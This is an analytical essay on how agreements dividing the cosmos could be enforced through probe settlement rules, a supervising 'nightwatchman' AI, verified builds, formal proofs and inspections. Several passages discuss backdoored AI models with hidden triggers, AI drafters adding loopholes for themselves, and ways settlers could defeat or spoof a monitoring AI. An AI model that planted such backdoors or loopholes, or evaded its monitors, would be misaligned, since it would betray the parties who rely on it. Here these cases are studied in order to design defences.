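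The parties could reduce this risk by having separate teams write the recognition test and letting a probe copy itself only if all the versions agreed. But the teams would work from the same agreement and might all misread a vague clause in the same way. A rule that was wrong about mergers might also work for billions of years before anyone noticed the error.

None of the arithmetic applies to a deliberate change either, because someone who rewrites the rule can compute a new checksum to match.

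### The society that a probe founds

The main weakness is that even a perfect rule binds only the self-copying probes, not the people or AI systems who live on what the probes build. Kowald remarked that probes, unlike living colonists, would never change their minds. Colonists might change theirs, and with a star's energy and the factories the probe had built, they could design a new probe without the rule and wouldn't need to tamper with the old one.

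Wiley expects probes and colonists to arrive together. If a civilisation consisted of computerised minds, its ships could carry colonists as easily as instruments, and the colonists would build the next ships while their colony was still growing. He also thinks that colonies would produce probes much sooner than their home world did, since they would start with its technology. In that case, colonists who were not bound by the probes' hard-coded limits would be building new probes almost as soon as the first one landed.

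Forgan doubts that civilisations could keep a ban on self-copying probes, because they are rarely united and a few individuals could build the probes in secret once technology is advanced enough. Each colony would have the same problem, so a small group within it could break the agreement.

The parties could try to extend the rule to every machine the probe builds, so that no factory would produce a probe without it. A factory would then need to recognise a probe from its parts, but engines, mining robots and computers all have ordinary uses. Colonists could use the restricted factories to make simple tools, and then use those to build an unrestricted factory. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control learning or evolving machines, and warn that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

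Another option is to send only machines and found no society. This would suit a party that only wanted to keep a region empty or build something there that needed no inhabitants. But Borgue and Hein think large-scale replication without human help would require something like artificial general intelligence, an AI as versatile as a person. Such a system might be able to design a new probe, just as colonists could.

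The harm that unbound descendants could do depends on whether the rightful owners reach their stars first. If every party launched on the same day at the same speed, a probe built in one galaxy could never reach another before the probe sent straight there from the Sun, because the direct route is the shortest. The owner could then keep what it held if defence had the advantage over attack.

That protection would disappear if the descendants built faster probes. If the first probes travelled at 80% of light speed and the descendants quickly built one that flew at 99%, they could reach a galaxy a million light years farther along the same line about 240,000 years before its owner's probes. They could also take any galaxy whose assigned probes had crashed or shut down by mistake.

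Releasing the cosmos in stages would create the same problem. If a galaxy had to stay empty for a thousand years after the first launches, descendants of the first settlers could get there before its owner, even at equal speeds, if their detour and building time added less than a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues say that a dominant institution would have to stop others from settling empty space, among other things, in order to last. A settlement rule cannot do this, because it governs only the probes that contain it. To hold the settlers to the agreement, the probe would have to carry something that could govern them after it landed, such as a nightwatchman AI.

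## A supervising AI aboard every probe

Forethought's essay of 26 August 2026 describes how a nightwatchman AI could hold settlers to an agreement by enforcing a few rules in the new system for as long as anyone lived there.

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does no more than protect people from violence, theft and broken contracts. *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance had already suggested, in passing, that a nightwatchman on every probe could stop a colony from sending probes to seize what belongs to others. Forethought develops this suggestion into a design. Its AI must also keep anyone from setting off a catastrophe that could spread to other systems, and prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

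### What the nightwatchman would do

No probe could leave the solar system without a supervising AI on board. This might delay the first launches, since people would have to settle the AI's design and the rules beforehand.

Once the probe had landed, the nightwatchman would need to keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to overcome every opponent in that system. It would begin with one, because the probe's machinery would be the only industry there, but keeping it would be harder. If colonists secretly built a factory with a thousandth of the nightwatchman's capacity and doubled it every year, they would catch up in ten years if the nightwatchman's capacity stayed the same. Forethought therefore expects that the nightwatchman might have to monitor the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligent systems, and make sure that each new system either shares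 its aims or can't interfere with it.

Colonists might also invent something the nightwatchman's designers never thought of. Forethought suggests holding back the first launches until technology is close to its limits, so that people know which dangers to guard against. The same delay would leave less for colonists to invent after launch.

The nightwatchman would also let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing. If the first probes all carry a nightwatchman, and no nightwatchman ever lets a probe leave without one, every settled system will have one, however many generations of probes it takes to get there. A single lapse would end this guarantee, because an unaccompanied probe could found a colony with no nightwatchman, and that colony could found others.

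Colonies could also use the nightwatchman to make contracts with each other. If Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda asked their nightwatchmen to enforce a trade, Andy's nightwatchman would check Andy's computers locally and compel him to keep his word. Earl would only have to trust that Andy's nightwatchman was the one everybody had agreed on. Unless the two made the deal before they parted, negotiating it would still take millions of years.

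Forethought is less sure about taxes, which a nightwatchman could collect to pay for things that no single colony would fund, such as scientific research, defence against aliens, or resources set aside for impartial moral purposes. The nightwatchman would also accept changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, as long as their messages could still reach it.

### Why it has to be there before the breach

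A distant authority could respond only after a breach. If defence had the advantage, that would be too late to recover a stolen galaxy. It would also be too late for the other two rules. Vacuum decay spreads at light speed, so it would arrive with the first sign of the breach and leave nobody to respond. If a colony's rulers created vast numbers of suffering minds, rescuers might arrive after the minds had suffered for millions of years, and the defences that protect a peaceful owner would keep the rescuers out.

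Each inhabited system would need its own nightwatchman. A single one for the whole Milky Way would be no better than a court on Earth, since a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Even within one star system, catching a probe after launch could be difficult. If the launcher were as far from its star as Neptune is from the Sun, a nightwatchman close to the star would see the launch a little over four hours late. If the probe was already travelling at 99% of light speed, a laser beam fired as soon as the nightwatchman saw the launch would need about five weeks to catch up, and the probe could change course in the meantime. The nightwatchman would do better to have equipment throughout the system and stop the launcher before it is finished.

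Such a launcher would be hard to hide if it worked like a gun. To bring a probe to 80% of light speed at 100,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, it would have to be about 60 million kilometres long, roughly the distance from the Sun to Mercury. A probe that could survive greater acceleration could use a shorter launcher, but nobody knows how much acceleration a probe could survive.

### Dangers that no allocation covers

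If parties wanted only to protect their shares, the nightwatchman could just guard departures. Forethought wants it to do more because one colony could ruin the others without taking any of their stars. This is called the "vulnerable universe hypothesis". Besides vacuum decay, possible causes include self-copying weapons and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. All of these are speculative, and Binder's 25% estimate for vacuum decay is one person's judgement about physics that nobody can yet test.

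If the danger is real, settling more stars increases it. Spreading out protects humanity against a local disaster such as an asteroid, because the other colonies survive. But it doesn't protect against a disaster that spreads at light speed, and every new colony is another place where someone might cause one. A hundred billion colonies would face as much of this risk in one century as a single colony would in a hundred billion centuries.

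The argument assumes that colonies' values drift apart. If advanced civilisations tended to reach the same moral conclusions, or all ran on similar AI systems, almost none might want to take such a gamble. But they would still have to agree on that question almost without exception. Agreement would also give less protection against a colony triggering the disaster without knowing that it could.

The rule against suffering has a different justification, since a colony that tortured its own inhabitants would pose no threat to its neighbours. Forethought is concerned about suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Some parties might refuse to sign an agreement dividing the cosmos unless it barred others from using their shares to cause such suffering.

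### How much each rule would require it to watch

To stop a colony from seizing other people's stars, the nightwatchman would have to monitor anything that could build or launch a fast probe. It could not detect a launch from energy use alone. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-ton probes needs 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, which a colony could save up over a century by setting aside about 570 billion watts, or one part in 670 trillion of the Sun's output. The nightwatchman would therefore have to look for launchers, engines and replicators, and Forethought thinks this could mean monitoring every large industrial facility in the system.

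How closely the nightwatchman would have to watch for vacuum decay depends on what could trigger it. Cosmic rays already collide at energies far above those in any particle collider, evidently without setting it off, so a trigger would probably have to be more extreme. If it took a large fraction of a star's energy, the nightwatchman would need to monitor only the biggest installations. If a cheap device could do it, the nightwatchman would have to inspect small laboratories as well. Forethought says that surveillance against vacuum decay would have to be extremely robust, whereas tax collection could be lax because a few people evading taxes would not be catastrophic.

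Enforcing the rule against suffering would intrude most on private life. If digital minds can suffer, a colony could hide suffering ones in any large computer. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a trillion digital minds that each used as much would need one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output, and engineers might manage with far less. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusted, would therefore have to check what the computers were running.

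It would also have to know what counts as suffering. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, the supplement accepts that defining torture and slavery is hard and that superintelligent AI may have to reflect on the exact limits. One open question is what makes an experience bad. A colony might fill thousands of artificial worlds with wild animals that starve and eat one another, and the nightwatchman would need to know whether to allow it. The commenter thinks AI systems good enough at philosophy to answer this could probably settle most other important philosophical questions with a little more time. If so, the parties would have good reason to finish that work before writing the rules.

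### How rarely it could fail

According to Forethought's essay, the nightwatchmen would have to be 100% reliable. A footnote in the newsletter version restates this as an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future.

If each of N systems has a chance p of ever failing, the expected number of failures is Np. When failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−Np). An expected number of one is therefore far too high, because it means a 63% chance of at least one failure. If "well below one" means 0.01, the chance of any failure is about 1%, and each system's chance of failing can be at most 0.01/N. The table gives this limit for 10¹¹ systems, less than half the number of stars in the Milky Way, and for 10²², about twice the number of stars within reach if every galaxy were as large as ours.

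| | 10¹¹ systems | 10²² systems |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of failure per system, ever | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| The same per year, spread over 150 billion years | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Tests without a failure needed to show it with 95% confidence | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Independent guardians needed per system, if each fails one time in 1,000 | 5 | 8 |

The 150 billion years is the time until the other groups of galaxies are causally disconnected from ours. For comparison, aviation regulators ask that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly one chance in 100,000 for a year of continuous flight. Even the figure for 10¹¹ systems is more than 10¹⁹ times stricter.

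Testing could not demonstrate this, but redundancy might achieve it. If a breach succeeds only when every guardian in the system misses it, each extra guardian makes failure 1,000 times less likely, so protecting a hundred billion times as many systems takes only three more guardians. Forethought relies on similar methods, naming backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet a written specification.

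This arithmetic holds only if the guardians fail independently. If each system had a one in a million chance that something, such as a clever colonist or a faulty sensor design, would defeat all its guardians together, there would be about 100,000 failures over 10¹¹ systems, however many guardians each system had. A flaw shared by every guardian everywhere could make them all fail at once.

A nightwatchman can also fail by attacking people who have done nothing wrong. If any of five guardians could attack alone, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking by mistake, about 500 million of the 10¹¹ systems would suffer an unjustified attack. Requiring several guardians to agree would reduce that number but let more breaches through.

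The strictness matters most for vacuum decay, where one failure could destroy every colony the bubble reached. The bubble would never reach galaxies that the expansion of space was carrying away too fast, but it could still destroy most of what an allocation had divided. Binder estimates a chance of about 75% that vacuum decay is impossible, in which case no such failure can happen. A stolen star or a cruel colony would be a smaller loss, and the rule against theft would matter less once every star had an owner in place. The parties might accept a few failures of the rules against theft and cruelty, which would allow cheaper and less intrusive surveillance.

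### Probes that could go without one

Forethought acknowledges in its newsletter's footnotes that requiring a nightwatchman on every probe is slightly stricter than necessary, because a very slow probe, or one that can't copy itself, threatens nobody. Nightwatchmen become necessary with the first probe that could win a race for territory if it tried, or that has technology advanced enough to set off a catastrophe that spreads. Forethought doesn't know where that threshold lies. It warns against sending probes first and nightwatchmen afterwards, because a colony that had gone wrong might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late.

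A probe's own speed is a poor guide to whether it could take a star that belongs to someone else. A probe travelling at 1% of light speed would take 1,000 years to reach a star ten light years away. The star's rightful owner, travelling at 80% of light speed, would take 12.5 years and could arrive first even after waiting 900 years. But if the agreement kept the star empty for 1,000 years, the slow probe would get there first. It could then build a faster probe, so the test should cover what a probe could build as well as how it flies.

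By that test, a slow craft with a replicator and a capable AI needs a nightwatchman, while a camera that flies past a star and sends back pictures does not. Cases in between would be harder to judge, such as a machine that can make most of its own parts but brings its microchips from home. A party that wanted to cheat would have a reason to describe its probe as one of these.

### Earlier versions and narrower rules

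Forethought acknowledges in its newsletter's footnotes that various people at the former Future of Humanity Institute and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had been thinking about similar ideas for some time. It also quotes a comment by Avi Parrack, who thought that a strong science of intelligence might allow a system that was powerful yet "verifiably restrained". Such a system could consist of highly intelligent but provably safe AIs, simpler programs that enforce fixed rules, or both.

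*AI 2040* gives AI systems a similar role on Earth. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, around 2040 people hand aligned AI systems the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes final control over nuclear weapons, but continue to make policy themselves. If a leader tried to launch the weapons in a coup, the AI would refuse. A nightwatchman would extend this division of power to every colony.

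Stricter and looser versions are also possible. A strict one would send out identical AIs whose values nobody could alter. Each would act alone in its own system, but together they could fight off an invasion by following shared rules without a commander, as ants do. In the loosest version, an unarmed AI would watch for dangerous projects, delete irrelevant data, and alert the neighbours.

Another scheme would link colonies by "heartbeats", which are regular, digitally signed messages. If a colony fell silent for long enough, the others would send someone to investigate, perhaps from a dedicated station nearby. This might work between neighbouring stars. Colonies ten light years away would notice the silence after ten years, and a ship at 80% of light speed would arrive 12.5 years later, well within the 40 years or so that Armstrong and Sandberg thought a newcomer would need to put a system's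 resources to use. For Andromeda, the two delays would total about 5.6 million years. The signature also proves only that the sender holds the right key, so rebels who captured the transmitter could keep the heartbeat going.

A settlement rule is easier to check than any of these, but it can't restrain colonists. A nightwatchman could judge any machine the colonists built, whatever its design, but it would have to be intelligent enough to recognize disguised machines and strong enough to stop the colonists.

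The supplement's version, which only guards departures, falls between the two. It would stop colonists from sending out unrestricted probes without requiring a theory of suffering or access to every computer. That is probably enough for an agreement that is only about who gets which stars. The parties could still put a settlement rule on the same probe as a backup in case the nightwatchman failed to start.

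### Cost and privacy

The extra weight on each probe might not matter much. If the nightwatchman weighed as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, launching probes to every reachable galaxy at 80% of light speed would take 12 hours instead of 6. Nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would weigh. The probe could instead carry only the program and build a computer for it on arrival, but the replicator would then work unsupervised until the computer was running.

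Running the supervising AI could use more resources. A nightwatchman that needed 1% of every system's resources to stay ahead would use up as much as the parties would lose by waiting 50 million years to launch, on Ord's figures for how slowly galaxies drift out of reach. It could therefore be worth spending a very long time making the nightwatchman smaller and more efficient, provided that nobody launched in the meantime.

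Some people object to being watched at all. Forethought's newsletter quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who saw in outer space "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". The nightwatchman would take that possibility away. It would have to detect superweapons, launches and attempts to blind or disable it. Forethought accepts that this surveillance would probably be extensive and would make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom or privacy. Forethought compares the scheme with the "freedom tags" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a discussion of how to protect a vulnerable world. Everyone on Earth would wear these devices so that a monitoring system could spot anyone building a catastrophic weapon. Forethought hopes that nightwatchmen would need to monitor only large-scale industry, not individuals.

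That hope fits the rule on departures better than the rule on suffering. If most people lived as digital minds, checking computers for suffering would mean inspecting the ones that ran their thoughts.

Forethought replies that the nightwatchman should enforce only its few rules and leave the colonists to govern themselves in every other way. It thinks other ways of preventing catastrophe would restrict freedom more, such as filling the universe with a single kind of happy matter or letting a wise AI make all the important decisions in every system. Someone who thought the catastrophes unlikely could answer that settlement rules alone would restrict freedom less than the nightwatchman or either alternative. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of one another's reach. On plausible theories, most lives would still lie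 ahead at that point, and no nightwatchmen would be left to prevent suffering.

### Whether anyone could prove its limits

Forethought accepts that no present government should have this power, because tools that catch terrorists can also find dissidents. Its proposal depends on building AI systems that provably do only a specified job. Forethought cites work on "structured transparency", which aims to let a system answer a permitted question without revealing anything else, much like a treaty AI that reports only whether a party has complied. It calls the need for such guarantees a crux, and would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

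Structured transparency limits what the nightwatchman reveals, but not how it uses its weapons. Omohundro's proven checking software might limit their use. The nightwatchman could use its full intelligence to search for hidden launchers, while a small program would let it use force only against objects that met a precise description.

Such a description is easiest to write for departures. A program could check whether an outgoing craft was carrying a working copy of the nightwatchman, though it would have to rely on sensors to detect the departure. Describing vacuum decay would require a complete theory of what could cause it, and describing suffering would require a definition that nobody has. Proofs might therefore be possible for the narrowest nightwatchman long before they are possible for the one that Forethought describes.

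It would be harder to prove anything about the AI inside. In Astral Codex Ten's best case for *AI 2040*, researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment they can prove. Until someone does this, the parties would be relying on tests, which the reliability figures show to be inadequate.

A proof would also apply only to the program the parties had examined. Each party would still want to know that the nightwatchman aboard a rival's probe was running that program and had no hidden loyalty to the rival.

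## Tampering and compromised code

Checksums catch random copying errors, but a saboteur who deliberately changes the code can compute a new checksum to match. The saboteur can also make the altered program behave normally until it matters. An altered seed probe would pass the change on to every copy it made.

### Where sabotage could enter

The earliest opportunity for tampering comes when the parties write the specification. A negotiator could win agreement to a definition that only their own side knows how to exploit. For example, the text might say that a probe has settled a star once it builds something on one of the star's planets. A party that had secretly designed probes that live off gas clouds could then multiply in a neighbour's territory without settling any star under that definition. Its probes would follow the agreed rules, so the breach would look like compliance. AI systems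 that helped with the drafting could also add loopholes for themselves, much as the two systems that design Consensus-1 do in *AI 2027*.

A treaty AI or a nightwatchman AI would also need training, and anyone who controls the computers or the data could tamper with it. Omohundro warns that intruders could insert backdoors into a model if its training site is insecure. A backdoor would benefit whoever knows its trigger, whether that is one of the parties, a disloyal engineer, or an AI system that prepared the training data. A nightwatchman with a backdoor might enforce the rules faithfully for a million years, then receive a signal and let one party's colonists launch unsupervised probes. Theoretical work suggests that a developer could hide behaviour in a trained model so well that no practical inspection would reveal it. A settlement rule written as an ordinary program that people can read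 avoids this particular risk.

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the file of instructions that a chip carries out. Anyone who alters the compiler or the chip can change what the program does without touching the source code. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists several real cases. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, and malicious code ended up in more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Even someone who isn't a party to a space agreement could sabotage it this way. A company that supplied everyone's compiler, or the government that controlled that company, could make a rival's probes shut down on arrival and leave their stars free for others.

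A launching party has its best chance to cheat after inspectors have approved a probe and before it launches. The party could swap the memory that holds the list of stars, or replace the whole probe. The inspectors' records would still show a flawless program, and the other parties might find out only when the probe reached their galaxy.

After arrival, the danger comes from the settlers, who would have physical access to the hardware, a star's energy, and as much time as they liked. The parties would probably have shared the nightwatchman's program so that each could check it, and settlers with a copy could practise attacks on simulated nightwatchmen. If one attempt in a billion worked and they could simulate a million a second, they would expect to find a working attack in about 17 minutes. The nightwatchman would have to stop such simulations, or rely on things that the shared program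 doesn't reveal, such as where it had placed its sensors. Settlers who captured a nightwatchman could also keep sending its normal reports, as with the heartbeats, while unsupervised probes left.

### Why reading the source is not enough

Two rivals could read every line of a settlement rule's source code together, agree that it was harmless, and still launch a probe running harmful code. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a compiler he had altered to put a secret password into a login program. The compiler also passed the alteration on to later versions of itself, so the source code of both programs looked clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted tools, and that such traps are harder to find the closer they are to the hardware.

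According to Wheeler, Thompson actually carried out the attack, though the altered compiler was never released to the public. Thompson made a mistake that a more careful saboteur would avoid, and the compiler grew by one byte each time someone recompiled it. His colleagues noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the trick stopped working, perhaps without realising what it was.

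If the parties to an allocation all used a corrupted compiler, it could add stars to one side's list whenever it compiled a settlement rule. The parties could try to read the executable instead of the source code, but an executable lacks the names and structure that make source code readable.

### Building the program more than once

Each party could compile the agreed source on its own machines and compare the results. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce bit-for-bit identical files, any difference shows that something has gone wrong on one side. Builds often differ for innocent reasons, such as a compiler that writes the time into its output, so the parties would have to remove those differences first. Wheeler recommends reproducible builds against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds. Malware inserted a backdoor while the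 company's systems were building its product, so an independent build from the same source would not have matched.

Reproducible builds don't help if every party uses the same corrupted compiler, because they would all get the same corrupted file. Diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler developed from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer, checks the compiler using a second, unrelated one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code, and the check goes as follows.

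1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its file will differ from the suspect's, because different compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source says.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way have translated the same source.

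If the suspect had been adding something hidden to itself, the file from step 2 would lack it and the comparison would fail. The second compiler can be slow or badly written, and can even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this test. To escape detection, a saboteur would have to corrupt both compilers, and the checkers can choose the second one after the saboteur has finished. Two rivals could each write their own second compiler and keep it secret until the test, so neither would need to trust the other's tools.

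Wheeler proved that the method works, given its assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, later used it. They rebuilt Mes on three operating systems with three versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components and all relied on GCC.

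Passing the test means only that the executable matches the source. The test would not detect a trap written openly into the source, so the parties would still have to read the source code.

Another party can apply the same idea to a trained network by repeating the training run on its own machines. Both sides would have to fix every random choice and the order of the arithmetic. Otherwise, two honest runs would produce different networks, and nobody could tell an innocent difference from a planted one. Omohundro describes a possible shortcut, a mathematical certificate that a model has been trained correctly on a given set of data. Neither method would remove a backdoor that came from the data, since every honest run would reproduce it.

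Chips are much harder to compare than files. Chip designers often have no legal right to know what is inside the components they license, and Wheeler notes that no simple test shows whether two chips are the same. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor with a hidden feature that a single employee at a chip factory could have planted. Such a feature can be as small as one logic gate, and it does nothing until an unlikely sequence of operations triggers it. A new X-ray technique may eventually let inspectors map a whole chip without destroying it. Meanwhile, the parties could run the same program on chips from two rival manufacturers and let the probe copy itself only if the outputs agree. A saboteur would then have to plant matching features in chips at both factories.

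### Keeping the program unchanged until launch

Once the parties have agreed on a file, they have to make sure the probes launch with that file. Finnveden and colleagues note that some militaries require two operators to launch a nuclear weapon. Under a similar rule for probes, nobody could open the store, load a program or operate the launcher without people from both sides present.

Digital signatures could extend joint custody to the software. Each party could hold its own signing key, and the probe's computer could be built to start only programs that every party had signed. The instructions that check the signatures would be stored in memory that nobody could rewrite. A treaty AI could run on machines in each party's territory and act only when all the machines reached the same result. A party that tampered with its own machine could then block a decision but not forge one.

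Requiring everyone's consent gives each party a veto, which a party with slower probes could use to hold up its rivals. The parties could instead appoint five custodians and require any three to sign. Then no two custodians could block a launch or approve a false program on their own. If each had a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance of three or more being corrupt would be about 0.1%. But custodians who answered to the same government would not be independent, and keys that could also authorise changes after launch would tempt thieves.

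The custodians would have to protect the agreed program and the launchers until the last launch, even if the parties released the cosmos in stages over a thousand years. Once a probe had left, it would have to protect itself.

### What a proof about code can guarantee

Joint custody and repeated builds keep a program unchanged, but they don't show what it does. Formal verification can prove that the program meets its specification. The proof holds no matter who wrote the program or what they intended, so it would rule out a backdoor that made the program break its specification.

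The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its proofs show that the source code does exactly what the specification describes. For some processors, they also show that the executable matches the source, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In a system set up as the proofs require, one program can't read or alter another's data, or block its resources, without permission. This separation could keep a nightwatchman's intelligent part from using its weapons unless the small checking program approved.

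The original seL4 proof, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. About 11 of those person-years went into the kernel's own proof and the rest into tools and methods. The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code around the kernel, including the code that starts the system.

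seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on. The hardware must work correctly and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of low-level code for the ARM version must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the system. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The secrecy proof also leaves out timing, so a program might still leak a secret through how long its operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on timing, on chips with several processors, and on the hardware that translates memory addresses.

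AI has made such proofs much faster to write. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof, while the two researchers designed the approach and the most important specifications. The proof covers the start-up code and low-level instructions that seL4's main proof assumes to be correct. It does not yet show that one program can't leak data to another, or that the system will always keep making progress.

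Other projects have verified software that people already use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its Claude model proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. That effort produced 180 million lines of proof, according to the title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal, which took 5.3 million lines of proof for the machine instructions alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents wrote a verified memory manager for the programming language OCaml, totaling over 100,000 lines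 of code and proof.

These results make it plausible that the parties could prove that a settlement rule and the small program controlling a nightwatchman's weapons are correct. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the judgement of a large neural network.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision, and a proof tool confirmed 49,280 claims about it. The supervision cost between a twentieth and a fortieth of what verification by hand would have. The software still had several critical defects that the proofs did not reveal.

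A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. If the parties proved that a probe copies itself only at stars on its list, the proof would still hold if the list included a neighbour's stars or the instruments mistook one star for another. A proof that no craft could leave without a working nightwatchman would mean little if "working" meant only that the nightwatchman had answered a test message before departure. Repeated builds, compiler checks and proofs would also fail to remove a loophole that a dishonest negotiator had put into the specification.

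The parties would therefore have to spend most of their effort on the specification, which must be short enough for people to read. They would also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, has had a bug that affected how reliably its checker rejected false proofs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean proof is important evidence, but people should run some tests on an AI-written one before relying on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

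Proof checkers can be small, which makes them easier to trust. Omohundro mentions a 708-line checker for Metamath, another proof language. Lean's checker also has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Rival parties could each write their own checker and accept only proofs that passed all of them.

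The program also runs on other software and on physical chips. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified file-compression program with unusual inputs. This exposed a memory error in the Lean software that the program ran on, which the proof did not cover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official mathematical description of the processor they were using, so a sound proof based on that description might not have applied to the real processor. Some memory chips also have physical flaws. Omohundro gives the example of "Row Hammer" attacks, in which repeated access to certain parts of a chip changes data that the program never touched. He suggests proving that the software never accesses memory in those patterns, but settlers who could open the chip would have easier ways to change its contents.

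### One design or many

Forethought says that a flaw shared by every nightwatchman would be a single point of vulnerability for all the colonies. It suggests that teams could build very different nightwatchmen to enforce the same policy, but accepts that having more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If the parties use one design everywhere, they have a 1% chance of losing everything. If they use 100 independent designs, each guarding 1% of the colonies, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If failures don't spread, the expected loss is 1% of the total either way. A party that most wants to avoid losing everything would then choose many designs, because the chance that all 100 fail is negligible.

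The comparison changes if one failure can ruin everyone, as vacuum decay could. The single design still has a 1% risk of total loss, but the 100 designs now have a 63% risk. Even if only one failure in ten spread to everyone, the expected loss with 100 designs would be about 10%, ten times the expected loss with one.

If all nightwatchmen shared a design, settlers who found a way to defeat theirs could broadcast it, and every colony that received the message could use the method. The message would travel as fast as any warning. With 100 designs, the method would work against about 1% of nightwatchmen. A colony that escaped its nightwatchman could also spread to other stars, but mainly while they were still empty.

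The parties could also put several designs into every system and let the majority decide. With three independent designs, each with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.03%, or about 1/33 of the risk with a single design, even for failures that spread. But as with separately written recognition tests, all three teams might misread the same clause. If the chance of that were 0.1%, the total risk would rise to about 0.13%.

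The number of guardian designs could also differ by rule. A few thoroughly checked designs in every system would suit the rule against vacuum decay, while designs for enforcing the rules against theft and cruelty could vary more between systems. But a guardian of property rights would need weapons too. If it had a backdoor, it could attack the guardian that watched for vacuum decay, so a local failure could endanger everyone.

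## Inspecting probes before launch

Proofs and matching builds protect an agreement only if the probe that leaves is the probe the parties approved. The last good chance to check comes just before launch, when an inspector would need to establish four things:

- The probe carries the agreed software and settlement rule, and its computer will run them.
- Nothing else on board can build copies of itself.
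- Nobody opens or alters the probe between inspection and departure.
- The launcher sends it towards the declared target.

The closest precedent for inspecting probes is nuclear arms control, in which rivals have checked each other's missiles for decades without revealing how their weapons work.

### What missile inspectors could check

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. According to an official history published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter around the clock for up to 13 years, but could never go inside. They did not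 need to go inside because every missile had to leave through a gate.

American inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its railcar, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, reports that in March 1990 the two sides disagreed over whether the machine was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. The two sides then changed the scanning procedure to meet Soviet concerns, and the machine was working by the end of the month. A disputed missile can still be searched for on Earth, but a disputed probe would be out of reach within minutes, so no probe should leave until both sides are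 satisfied.

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover if the number was still obvious. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it.

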